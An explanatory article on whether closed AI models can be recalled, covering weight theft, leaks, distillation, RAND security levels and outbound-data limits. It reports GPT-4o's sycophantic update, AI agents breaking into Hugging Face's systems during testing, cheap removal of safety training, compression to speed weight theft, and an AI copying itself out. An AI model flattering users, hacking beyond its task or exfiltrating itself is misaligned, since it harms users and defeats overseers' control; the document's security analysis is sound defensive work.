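# Can a closed AI model be recalled? Weight theft, leaks and distillation

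## What it means to recall an AI model

Recalling an AI model means ending all use of it, or of one version of it, after its release. The developer does this by withdrawing access or replacing the model with another version. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells its answers over the internet can do this within days, but a company that has published the model for download cannot, because other people hold copies.

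EU law uses the term more loosely. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of an AI system, or to take it out of service or disable its use. Because the definition depends only on the measure's aim, a measure can count as a recall even if some copies keep running. Returning a product also makes more sense for a car than for a file, since whoever sends a file back still has it.

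### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that weights do nothing without a separate program, the inference software, which carries out the calculations they encode. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), a usable open release contains the complete weights, a full description of the model's architecture (its structure before training), enough code to run the model, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model reads.

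A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who obtains the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. They still need computing power and the model's architecture, but RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

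When a customer uses a closed model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer types into a chat page or uses a program that sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software use the model. Filters on the provider's servers may check the request before the inference software runs it through the weights and produces an answer one token at a time. More filters may check the answer before the customer receives it. The provider can record the whole exchange, and each new request works only if the provider's servers accept it.

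With an open-weight model, all of this happens on a machine the user owns or rents, without the developer's involvement. If the developer takes down the download page, publishes a warning or goes out of business, the file on the user's disk still works as before. Developers can ship filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls these trivial for the user to switch off.

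Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for casual users. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it.

Bengio and colleagues list four kinds of closed model: those that outsiders cannot use at all, those that people can use only through one application, those with an API, and those that customers can also fine-tune (train further for their own purposes) through the API. The provider keeps the weights in all four cases.

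### What a provider can do after a closed release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, drew up a catalogue of measures for a developer who discovers a danger after launch. With the ordinary business of replacing and retiring models added, a provider's options run roughly from mild to severe:

- It can add filters, for instance to block answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus. It can also remove features, such as the ability to browse the web or to fine-tune the model.
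- It can restrict customers: ban some, cap the number of requests per hour, or serve only an approved list.
- It can roll back to an earlier version, for everyone at once.
- It can suspend access altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) itself uses the word "recalling".
- It can retire the model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as the reason for such retirements.

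Filters and customer limits restrict how a model is used but leave it available, so they are not a full recall. Retirement need not be permanent. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make the models available again. Destroying the weights is a further step, which O'Brien and colleagues list separately under decommissioning.

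All of these measures have drawbacks. A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model and send those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals that caused little disruption of this kind. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. *Deployment Corrections* raises the concern that companies will hesitate more once hospitals, banks and other companies' software rely on their models. The measures also work only if the developer controls access to the model, so the paper's first recommendation is to keep that control, with particular care where a partner company also has the weights.

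### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI carried out a recall of the simplest kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install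 or return anything.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later suspected that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This account comes from OpenAI itself, though it reflects poorly on the company.

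The recall worked because OpenAI controlled the service and had a better version to go back to. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later the same year. It was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

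The case was also easy because hardly anyone had a reason to preserve a chatbot that flattered too much. But the people most likely to misuse a model that turns out to be good at hacking, for example, are also the most likely to want a copy. Even a perfect recall only prevents future use, so the rollback did not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice during those few days.

### How a capability can outlast a recall

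When a provider switches off a model, it disables only its own copies. There are three ways somebody else may still have the capability.

Someone may have stolen the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe the possible thieves as ranging from amateur hackers to states. The thief has an exact copy of the model, with every ability it had on the day of the theft, but without the filters, logs and account bans on the provider's servers. The weights still reflect the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can undo this with further training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. A thief may also take the weights from the company's machines before the model is released, when there is nothing yet to recall.

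The weights may also leak through someone trusted with them, such as an employee, a business partner or an outside tester. This too produces an exact copy, which can be used in the same ways as a stolen one. A leaked copy may spread further, though, because a spy service has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, whereas a leaker may post the file where anyone can download it, which in effect makes the closed model an open-weight one. RAND counted at least one such irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

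The remaining case is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But a customer can also distil a closed model without taking its weights, by collecting its answers through the API and training a student on them. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that providers restrict this, and gives the example of OpenAI, which forbids customers to use its API to build competing models.

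Distillation gives the copier an approximation of the teacher. The student has its own weights and resembles the teacher most on the kinds of requests that the copier collected. It lacks the teacher's original safeguards, because the filters around the teacher aren't part of its answers, and the student learns the teacher's refusals only if the copier collected some and chose to keep them. Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute and has accused three Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation, says that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". A copier can add its own safeguards, but the teacher's owner has no say in whether that happens. A recall cuts off the supply of new answers but doesn't affect a student that has already finished its training.

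### Why this matters before release

Developers test models for dangers before release but never find all of them. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons, including that some problems appear only when a model meets other systems or inventive users, and that researchers keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its launch. If a developer can undo a release, a danger it missed may do harm for only a few days, but otherwise the developer has to find that danger before release.

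*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. It holds that an open-weight model should be treated as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Closed models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds" because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk, provided that the company governs itself well. Evaluators can test a closed model as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, but for an open-weight model they have to assess what a well-equipped adversary could get it to do by training it further.

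A developer can also take the reversible steps first. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete.

A rough calculation shows how the chance of an escaped copy enters into this. Suppose that a fault gets past testing with probability *p* and does harm *h* for each day that people use the model. The provider needs *d* days to notice the fault and recall the model. With probability *q*, a copy has escaped by then and stays in use for *D* days in all. The expected harm is

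*p* × *h* × [(1 − *q*) × *d* + *q* × *D*]

Testing lowers *p*, and recall keeps the bracket small. If a model is recalled after four days, about what OpenAI needed, and no copy can escape, the bracket is 4. For an open-weight release, *q* is 1, and the bracket is 730 if people go on using the copies for two years. If the closed model has a 1 per cent chance of escape, the bracket is about 11, nearly three times what it would be with a perfectly reliable recall. These inputs are made up, apart from the four days, and the formula treats a day's use of the escaped copy as being as harmful as a day's use of the original. This overstates the harm from a poor imitation and understates the harm from a stolen model whose users have removed its safeguards. Still, the example suggests that even a small chance of escape could considerably affect how much testing a closed model needs.

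Estimating that chance, and the quality of the copies, requires several kinds of evidence. Policy researchers have argued from how hosted access works, and security specialists have estimated which attackers could obtain which companies' weights. The public record of leaks is short, and a successful theft might never appear in it. Researchers have copied parts of models through public interfaces under controlled conditions. Companies and governments have reported copying on a much larger scale, mostly based on records that outsiders cannot inspect. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 is one real recall of a frontier model. Other evidence includes measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up, tests of defences against distillation, and laws and company policies that assume some power of recall. Much of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic sells access to closed models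 and Z.AI publishes weights, so each has a commercial stake in how reversible people believe a closed release to be.

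## The argument that closed release can be undone

The main argument for closed release is that a developer can end people's access to a model but cannot take back a model file it has given away. Shevlane made this argument in *Structured Access* (2022), before ChatGPT came out. The paper treats a trained model as both information and a tool, because people can inspect, copy and share the file, and can also run it to do useful work. A developer can hand over the file, or it can keep the file and let people use the model within limits, as a keycard gives someone the use of certain rooms in a building. Shevlane thinks the inability to take back a file is a serious problem because developers find it hard to forecast what a technology will do once people have it, and because the first recipients can pass the file on to others.

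Publishing only part of a model doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers thought their chatbot, DialoGPT, often gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could produce no text unless they found a substitute for that code online, which would give them the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no level of disclosure allows only good uses. A developer that hosts the model can instead withdraw a harmful ability and leave the rest available.

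*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. More open access lets outsiders study the model better but gives its developer less control over the risks. As a compromise, some developers let only approved applicants download the weights. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, considers this barrier useful but unreliable, since the developer cannot see whether an approved researcher sends the file to a colleague.

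Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, only makes sense if the developer can stop between stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms in the meantime. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

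*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that an open release has no "undo" function, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have a good reason to refuse the corrected version. The paper accepts that openness has done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. But it claims that some highly capable future models will be too risky to open, "at least initially", and recommends against opening them. A developer can always open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. If it is unsure how dangerous a model is, it can keep both options available by releasing the model closed while it finds out.

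The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, accepted the same facts but chose a different policy. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The agency reasoned that because weights are difficult to "un-release", any restriction would work best on models that had not yet been released. But it found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also recognized that under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

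NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a model's size affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A government could probably make a huge open-weight model harder to use at scale, even though it could not retrieve the files. Still, hardly anyone disputes that released files cannot be recalled, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this as a reason for treating misuse of open weights as an international concern.

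### The marginal-risk objection

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that developers cannot take weights back, but argue that this alone doesn't show that open release is dangerous. They say a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or promote open models, though the lead authors are academics.

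They propose six steps for assessing a particular danger. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and then describes the existing defences against it. The analyst then asks how much risk open models add and how easily society could adapt its defences, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. A model that repeats facts about pathogens from Wikipedia adds little risk. Open image generators add much more, because people have trained them to make fake sexual pictures of specific individuals, and many run on an ordinary laptop.

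When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They say this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the risk. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, but that judgement applies to the models of early 2024. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack abilities, according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

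The objection also applies to closed release. Kapoor and colleagues write that closed developers can "in theory" restrict or block access, and they warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking how good its safeguards are. A provider has to notice misuse before it can respond, and this can be hard. For example, a request to find a vulnerability may look the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

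There are two good replies to the marginal-risk objection. First, Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 5 per cent over the level before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. Second, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse. Recall is best understood as insurance against unforeseen dangers, because those are the cases in which a developer would most want to be able to change its mind.

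Being able to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. Scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has retired, which Kapoor and colleagues count against closed models. NTIA notes that an established company may cut off access for a start-up that threatens its business. Shevlane answers the related complaint that hosting concentrates power in the developer by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. On this view, handing out copies lets users do as they like with the model but gives them no say over how others use it.

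Marginal risk is also the right measure of how much a recall helps. A recall takes away only what people could do with the model and can't do without it, which may be little.

### When a recall removes a capability

For a recall to put a capability out of everyone's reach, four things have to be true when the provider acts:

- Nobody else holds the weights.
- The answers that customers have already collected are not enough to rebuild the capability.
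- Nobody can freely download an equally capable model.
- The provider can close every channel through which people use the model, including cloud partners and government installations.

Theft or a leak breaks the requirement about weights. Shevlane, an early advocate of hosting, lists strong defences against theft among what a developer needs for structured access to work. Bengio and colleagues think current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers.

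Suspending access doesn't end the danger of theft, because the weights remain on the provider's machines, where thieves can keep trying to get them. The model may even become a more attractive target, since people who want it can no longer buy access. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so they could be stolen at any point in that time.

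Distillation is gradual, unlike open release or weight theft, which hands over the whole model at once. Someone copying a closed model through its API has to collect answers over weeks or months, so an early recall leaves them with fewer. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests each user may make, which also slows copying. How many answers a copier needs is an empirical question and presumably depends on the capability, since a narrow skill might take only a modest number.

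Even if a provider protects its weights perfectly and stops every copier, a recall can achieve nothing if another developer has published an equally good model. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, and Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. After that point, a recall may do some harm if it moves people from a monitored service to an unmonitored model. However, the open model has to be equally good at the dangerous task. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that one model may replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. A recall might therefore keep plenty of value even when an open model has a similar average score on benchmarks.

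The remaining requirement concerns the provider's own distribution. Some unofficial channels, such as proxy services that resell access to a closed model while hiding who sent the requests, stop working as soon as the provider's servers stop responding. Copies on other organisations' machines are harder to withdraw. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the provider may need that company to shut it down, which a contract can require. If a government runs a copy on a network cut off from the internet, the provider cannot switch it off remotely, and the government may not want to give it up.

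Shevlane considers a comparable problem in self-driving cars, which need their software on board because they may lose their connection. A developer can give this software a licence key that expires, so it stops working unless the developer renews the key. Shevlane expects this to be less secure than hosting. An expiring key might still be the best a provider can do for an isolated installation, if the provider sets up the expiry before delivering the model.

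### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented inputs shows how two of these failures, theft and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model, affect the value of a recall. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which someone steals the weights and uses them (earlier, *h* stood for daily harm). A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of this in the first year, and a rate of 1 means about 63 per cent. Let *T* be the time from release to recall, and *L* the time from release until anyone can download an equally capable model.

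If the rate of theft is constant, the chance that no thief is using the model by time *t* is *e*^(−*ht*). The recall denies people the capability at a given moment only if that moment falls between *T* and *L* and no thief has the model in use by then. Adding up the chances over the whole period from *T* to *L* gives the expected time for which the recall denies the capability:

(*e*^(−*hT*) − *e*^(−*hL*)) / *h*

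The table gives the result for a recall two months after release.

| Yearly rate of theft and use (*h*) | Equal open model after 6 months | Equal open model after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no theft) | 4.0 months | 22.0 months |
| 0.1 | 3.9 months | 19.8 months |
| 1 | 2.9 months | 8.5 months |

When open models follow within six months, a recall can deny the capability for at most four months, whatever the provider spends on security. A tenfold increase in the rate of theft shortens that time by only about one month, but with a two-year lead it shortens it by about eleven. At the higher rate of theft, a recall would be expected to deny the capability for only 10.2 months even if the lead were permanent. A company far ahead of its rivals therefore has the most to gain from being able to recall its model, but that ability also depends the most on its security.

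The model also quantifies the difference between suspending access and destroying the weights. If the provider could delete every copy at the moment of recall, a thief could succeed only in the first two months. With *h* at 1 and a two-year lead, the expected time would rise from 8.5 to 18.6 months. But deletion would stop the provider from studying the fault or restoring the AI model after fixing it, so few providers are likely to choose it. Moving the weights to offline storage might provide much of the same benefit.

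The most important omission is distillation. The formula treats *L* as a fixed date, but answers collected from the closed model can help another developer catch up sooner. If they cut the lag from 24 months to 12, with *h* at 0.1, the expected time falls from 19.8 months to 9.4, nearly as large a loss as the tenfold increase in theft causes. Even a provider with excellent security could lose about half the value of a recall through its own API. Recalling early starts the period of denial sooner and may also delay its end.

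The formula's other simplifications could make it overstate or understate the effect of a recall. The rate of theft might rise after a well-publicised recall, or fall if the provider takes the weights offline. A partner or a government might keep its copy running, so the denial would be incomplete from the first day. The formula also treats the capability as available to everyone once a single thief is using it, though everyone else may still be shut out. If the thief is an intelligence service that shares the model with nobody, this badly understates what the recall achieved.

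### Whom a recall shuts out

Commey's model of whether developers should withhold weights addresses that last problem by giving each group its own rate of finding a substitute. The rate covers every route, including theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and releases by competitors. In the paper's illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 a year for the many scattered people who defend computer systems. An adversary therefore has a 61 per cent chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders more than adversaries.

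This result depends on the assumed rates. With an adversary rate of 0.2 and a defender rate of 1.5, the chances after a year are 18 and 78 per cent respectively, and withholding mostly delays the adversaries. Opportunistic misusers, a separate group in the model, have few ways to steal or copy anything, so withholding denies them nearly the whole capability.

Commey then compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Controlled access came out best in 18 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That figure fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent with a wider one. Commey stresses that these percentages describe the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled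 access came out best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter of the range where such misuse was lowest, and in 38 per cent where it was highest.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to recall. Withdrawing a model should be most effective against large numbers of people with few resources, and least effective against a state that has already stolen the model or built an equivalent. Withdrawal also takes the model away from defenders, who may by then have built it into their work. A provider that recalls a model good at finding vulnerabilities would have to consider how many defenders could get a substitute, and how soon.

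## Assessments of how well model weights are protected

A recall achieves less if somebody has already stolen the weights, but nobody has published a measured rate of theft. Companies and their critics rely on expert judgement instead, and often express it using the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024. The levels run from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which might keep out the most capable states.

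### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people and read academic papers, government documents and reports by security companies. Fourteen of the interviewees worked for frontier AI companies. They knew the systems well, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the study recommended. The rest included six government specialists in information security and two experts on insider threats.

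From this material the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it altogether. The other five cover attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data or networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion. The AI-specific category includes model extraction and distillation, which need no access to the weights file. The researchers found that real attacks on computer systems had used the vast majority of the 38 vectors.

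The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They had to assume an average technology company with only basic security, and to judge each vector as a single step towards a theft. Most of them commented on a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are rough averages of their judgements. A high score therefore means that a single operation would probably get past that step, but it doesn't measure the chance that anyone steals the weights.

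Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. The figures in the table are upper limits for a single operation, and the last column lists a few of the many measures RAND adds at each level.

| Attackers | Resources | Level meant to stop them | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
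| Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 | Tight limits on who can copy weights, two independent layers of defence |
| Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Limits on outbound data built into hardware, four layers |
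| The most capable states, on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Insiders have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. SL2 doesn't cover them, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent firewalls could still lose its model if an engineer left a copy on a poorly guarded server.

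The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The scale is therefore most reliable at its lower levels, which cover the attackers who matter least to national security.

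### How far away the highest level is

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. It expected parts of that level to take years to build and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for a closed model sold commercially, because customers have to reach it over the internet.

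The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), companies would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and data too large for its deliberately narrow link would have to travel on encrypted disks. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

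Current chips are one obstacle to protecting weights. Some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chipmakers need years to add stronger protections, so AI companies would have to ask for them well in advance.

The isolated network is for training models and for a company's own use of them. It includes no way to serve customers over the internet, so it would suit a recalled model better than one still on sale.

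### What the companies have promised

Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 standard. The standard's aim, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company had not established that Opus 4 needed this much protection, but adopted the measures early to practise and improve them.

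In a shorter announcement, Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. This is close to SL3, but SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against sophisticated insiders.

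Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety plans, DeepMind's policy recommends security from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, depending on what a model can do. The policy reserves SL4 for models that can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, without details or any way to hold the company to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that DeepMind says it left out the details because it expects the measures needed for each level to change substantially.

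OpenAI, Meta and xAI have also made commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including these three, and lists the security of model weights as a common element. The level of protection may still differ, since OpenAI and xAI, for example, could both promise to guard their weights but have different attackers in mind.

In Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside commentator estimated in 2026 that the leading companies' security was broadly equivalent to SL3, and so not enough to stop states. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 was the right target for the models of its time, where the worry was that criminals would steal a model and publish it. It also argues that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt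 SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would put it under time pressure.

### Who has checked

Most of these assessments rely on what the companies say about themselves. METR and AI Lab Watch compared policies, but a company with an excellent policy can still have a badly configured server. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks companies on safety. Anthropic came first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the ranking combines six areas, from risk assessment to governance, so a company's place in it is weak evidence of how hard its weights are to steal.

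Outsiders may well have tested some of these defences in private. RAND's security levels require an outside review from SL2 upwards, and SL3 requires testing by an elite external team with generous funding, access to the company's code and an employee's login. Any company that meets SL3 has therefore been tested this way, but the public would know only if the company or the testers published the results.

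The methods for such audits are still under development. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from this recommendation. The firm, then called Pattern Labs, also employed a co-author of RAND's 2024 study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also argues for rigorous third-party assessment.

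### Whether AI has made theft easier

AI models have become much better at hacking since RAND collected its ratings. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could complete security tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 the best models were starting to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

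In August 2026 OpenAI described how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had first worked together to exploit a flaw in Artifactory, a file-storage tool OpenAI used in its security testing. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the tool's maker didn't yet know about it. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

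OpenAI points out that the agents lacked the safeguards its products have, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. But a thief would not use those safeguards either, so the episode is fair evidence of what a model can do without them. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings.

This matters for RAND's scale, which defines attackers by their staff, money and expertise. If AI can do the work of experienced hackers, ten people might be able to mount an operation that used to take a hundred, and a company at SL3 would face attackers it had not prepared for. The change should be largest for conventional hacking, since AI is less obviously useful for breaking into a building or bribing an engineer. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, so it is hard to say which side has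 gained more.

The published ratings do not settle how well model weights are protected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's latest study of AI security, reprints the 2024 attacker classes with the same budgets and staff numbers. Its own ratings come mainly from a workshop in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's disclosures.

An AI model could also try to copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

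### Limits on outbound data

The weights of a leading model are a very large file, which helps defenders. If a company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief needs longer to get them out and has more time to make a mistake. Anthropic introduced such limits as part of ASL-3, though it called them "preliminary". It hopes eventually to set them so low that a thief who had already taken over much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights unnoticed.

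Copying a 1.4-terabyte model out of a network takes about three hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 16 days at 1 megabyte per second. RAND proposes much stricter limits. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights might share a channel that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware would limit all outbound traffic in a year to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights.

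Thieves can compress the file, however. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They compressed a small open-weight model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 16-fold and then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount in its original training text. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6 per cent.

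The table shows what compression does to the time a thief needs.

| Limit on outbound data | Full file (1.4 TB) | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 16 days | 1 day | 4 hours |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 400 years | 25 years | 4 years |

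The last column is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that larger models seem easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-parameter model kept most of its numerical detail at extreme compression. They inferred that 100-fold compression or more might be possible, but did not show that such a copy would still perform well. A company may also store its model in a partly compressed form, so a thief would gain less by compressing it further. RAND partly allowed for compression by advising companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. With that allowance, stealing a 16-fold compressed copy would take over 12 years under the SL4 limit.

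The longer a theft takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. If defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 16 days succeeds about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one who needs a single day.

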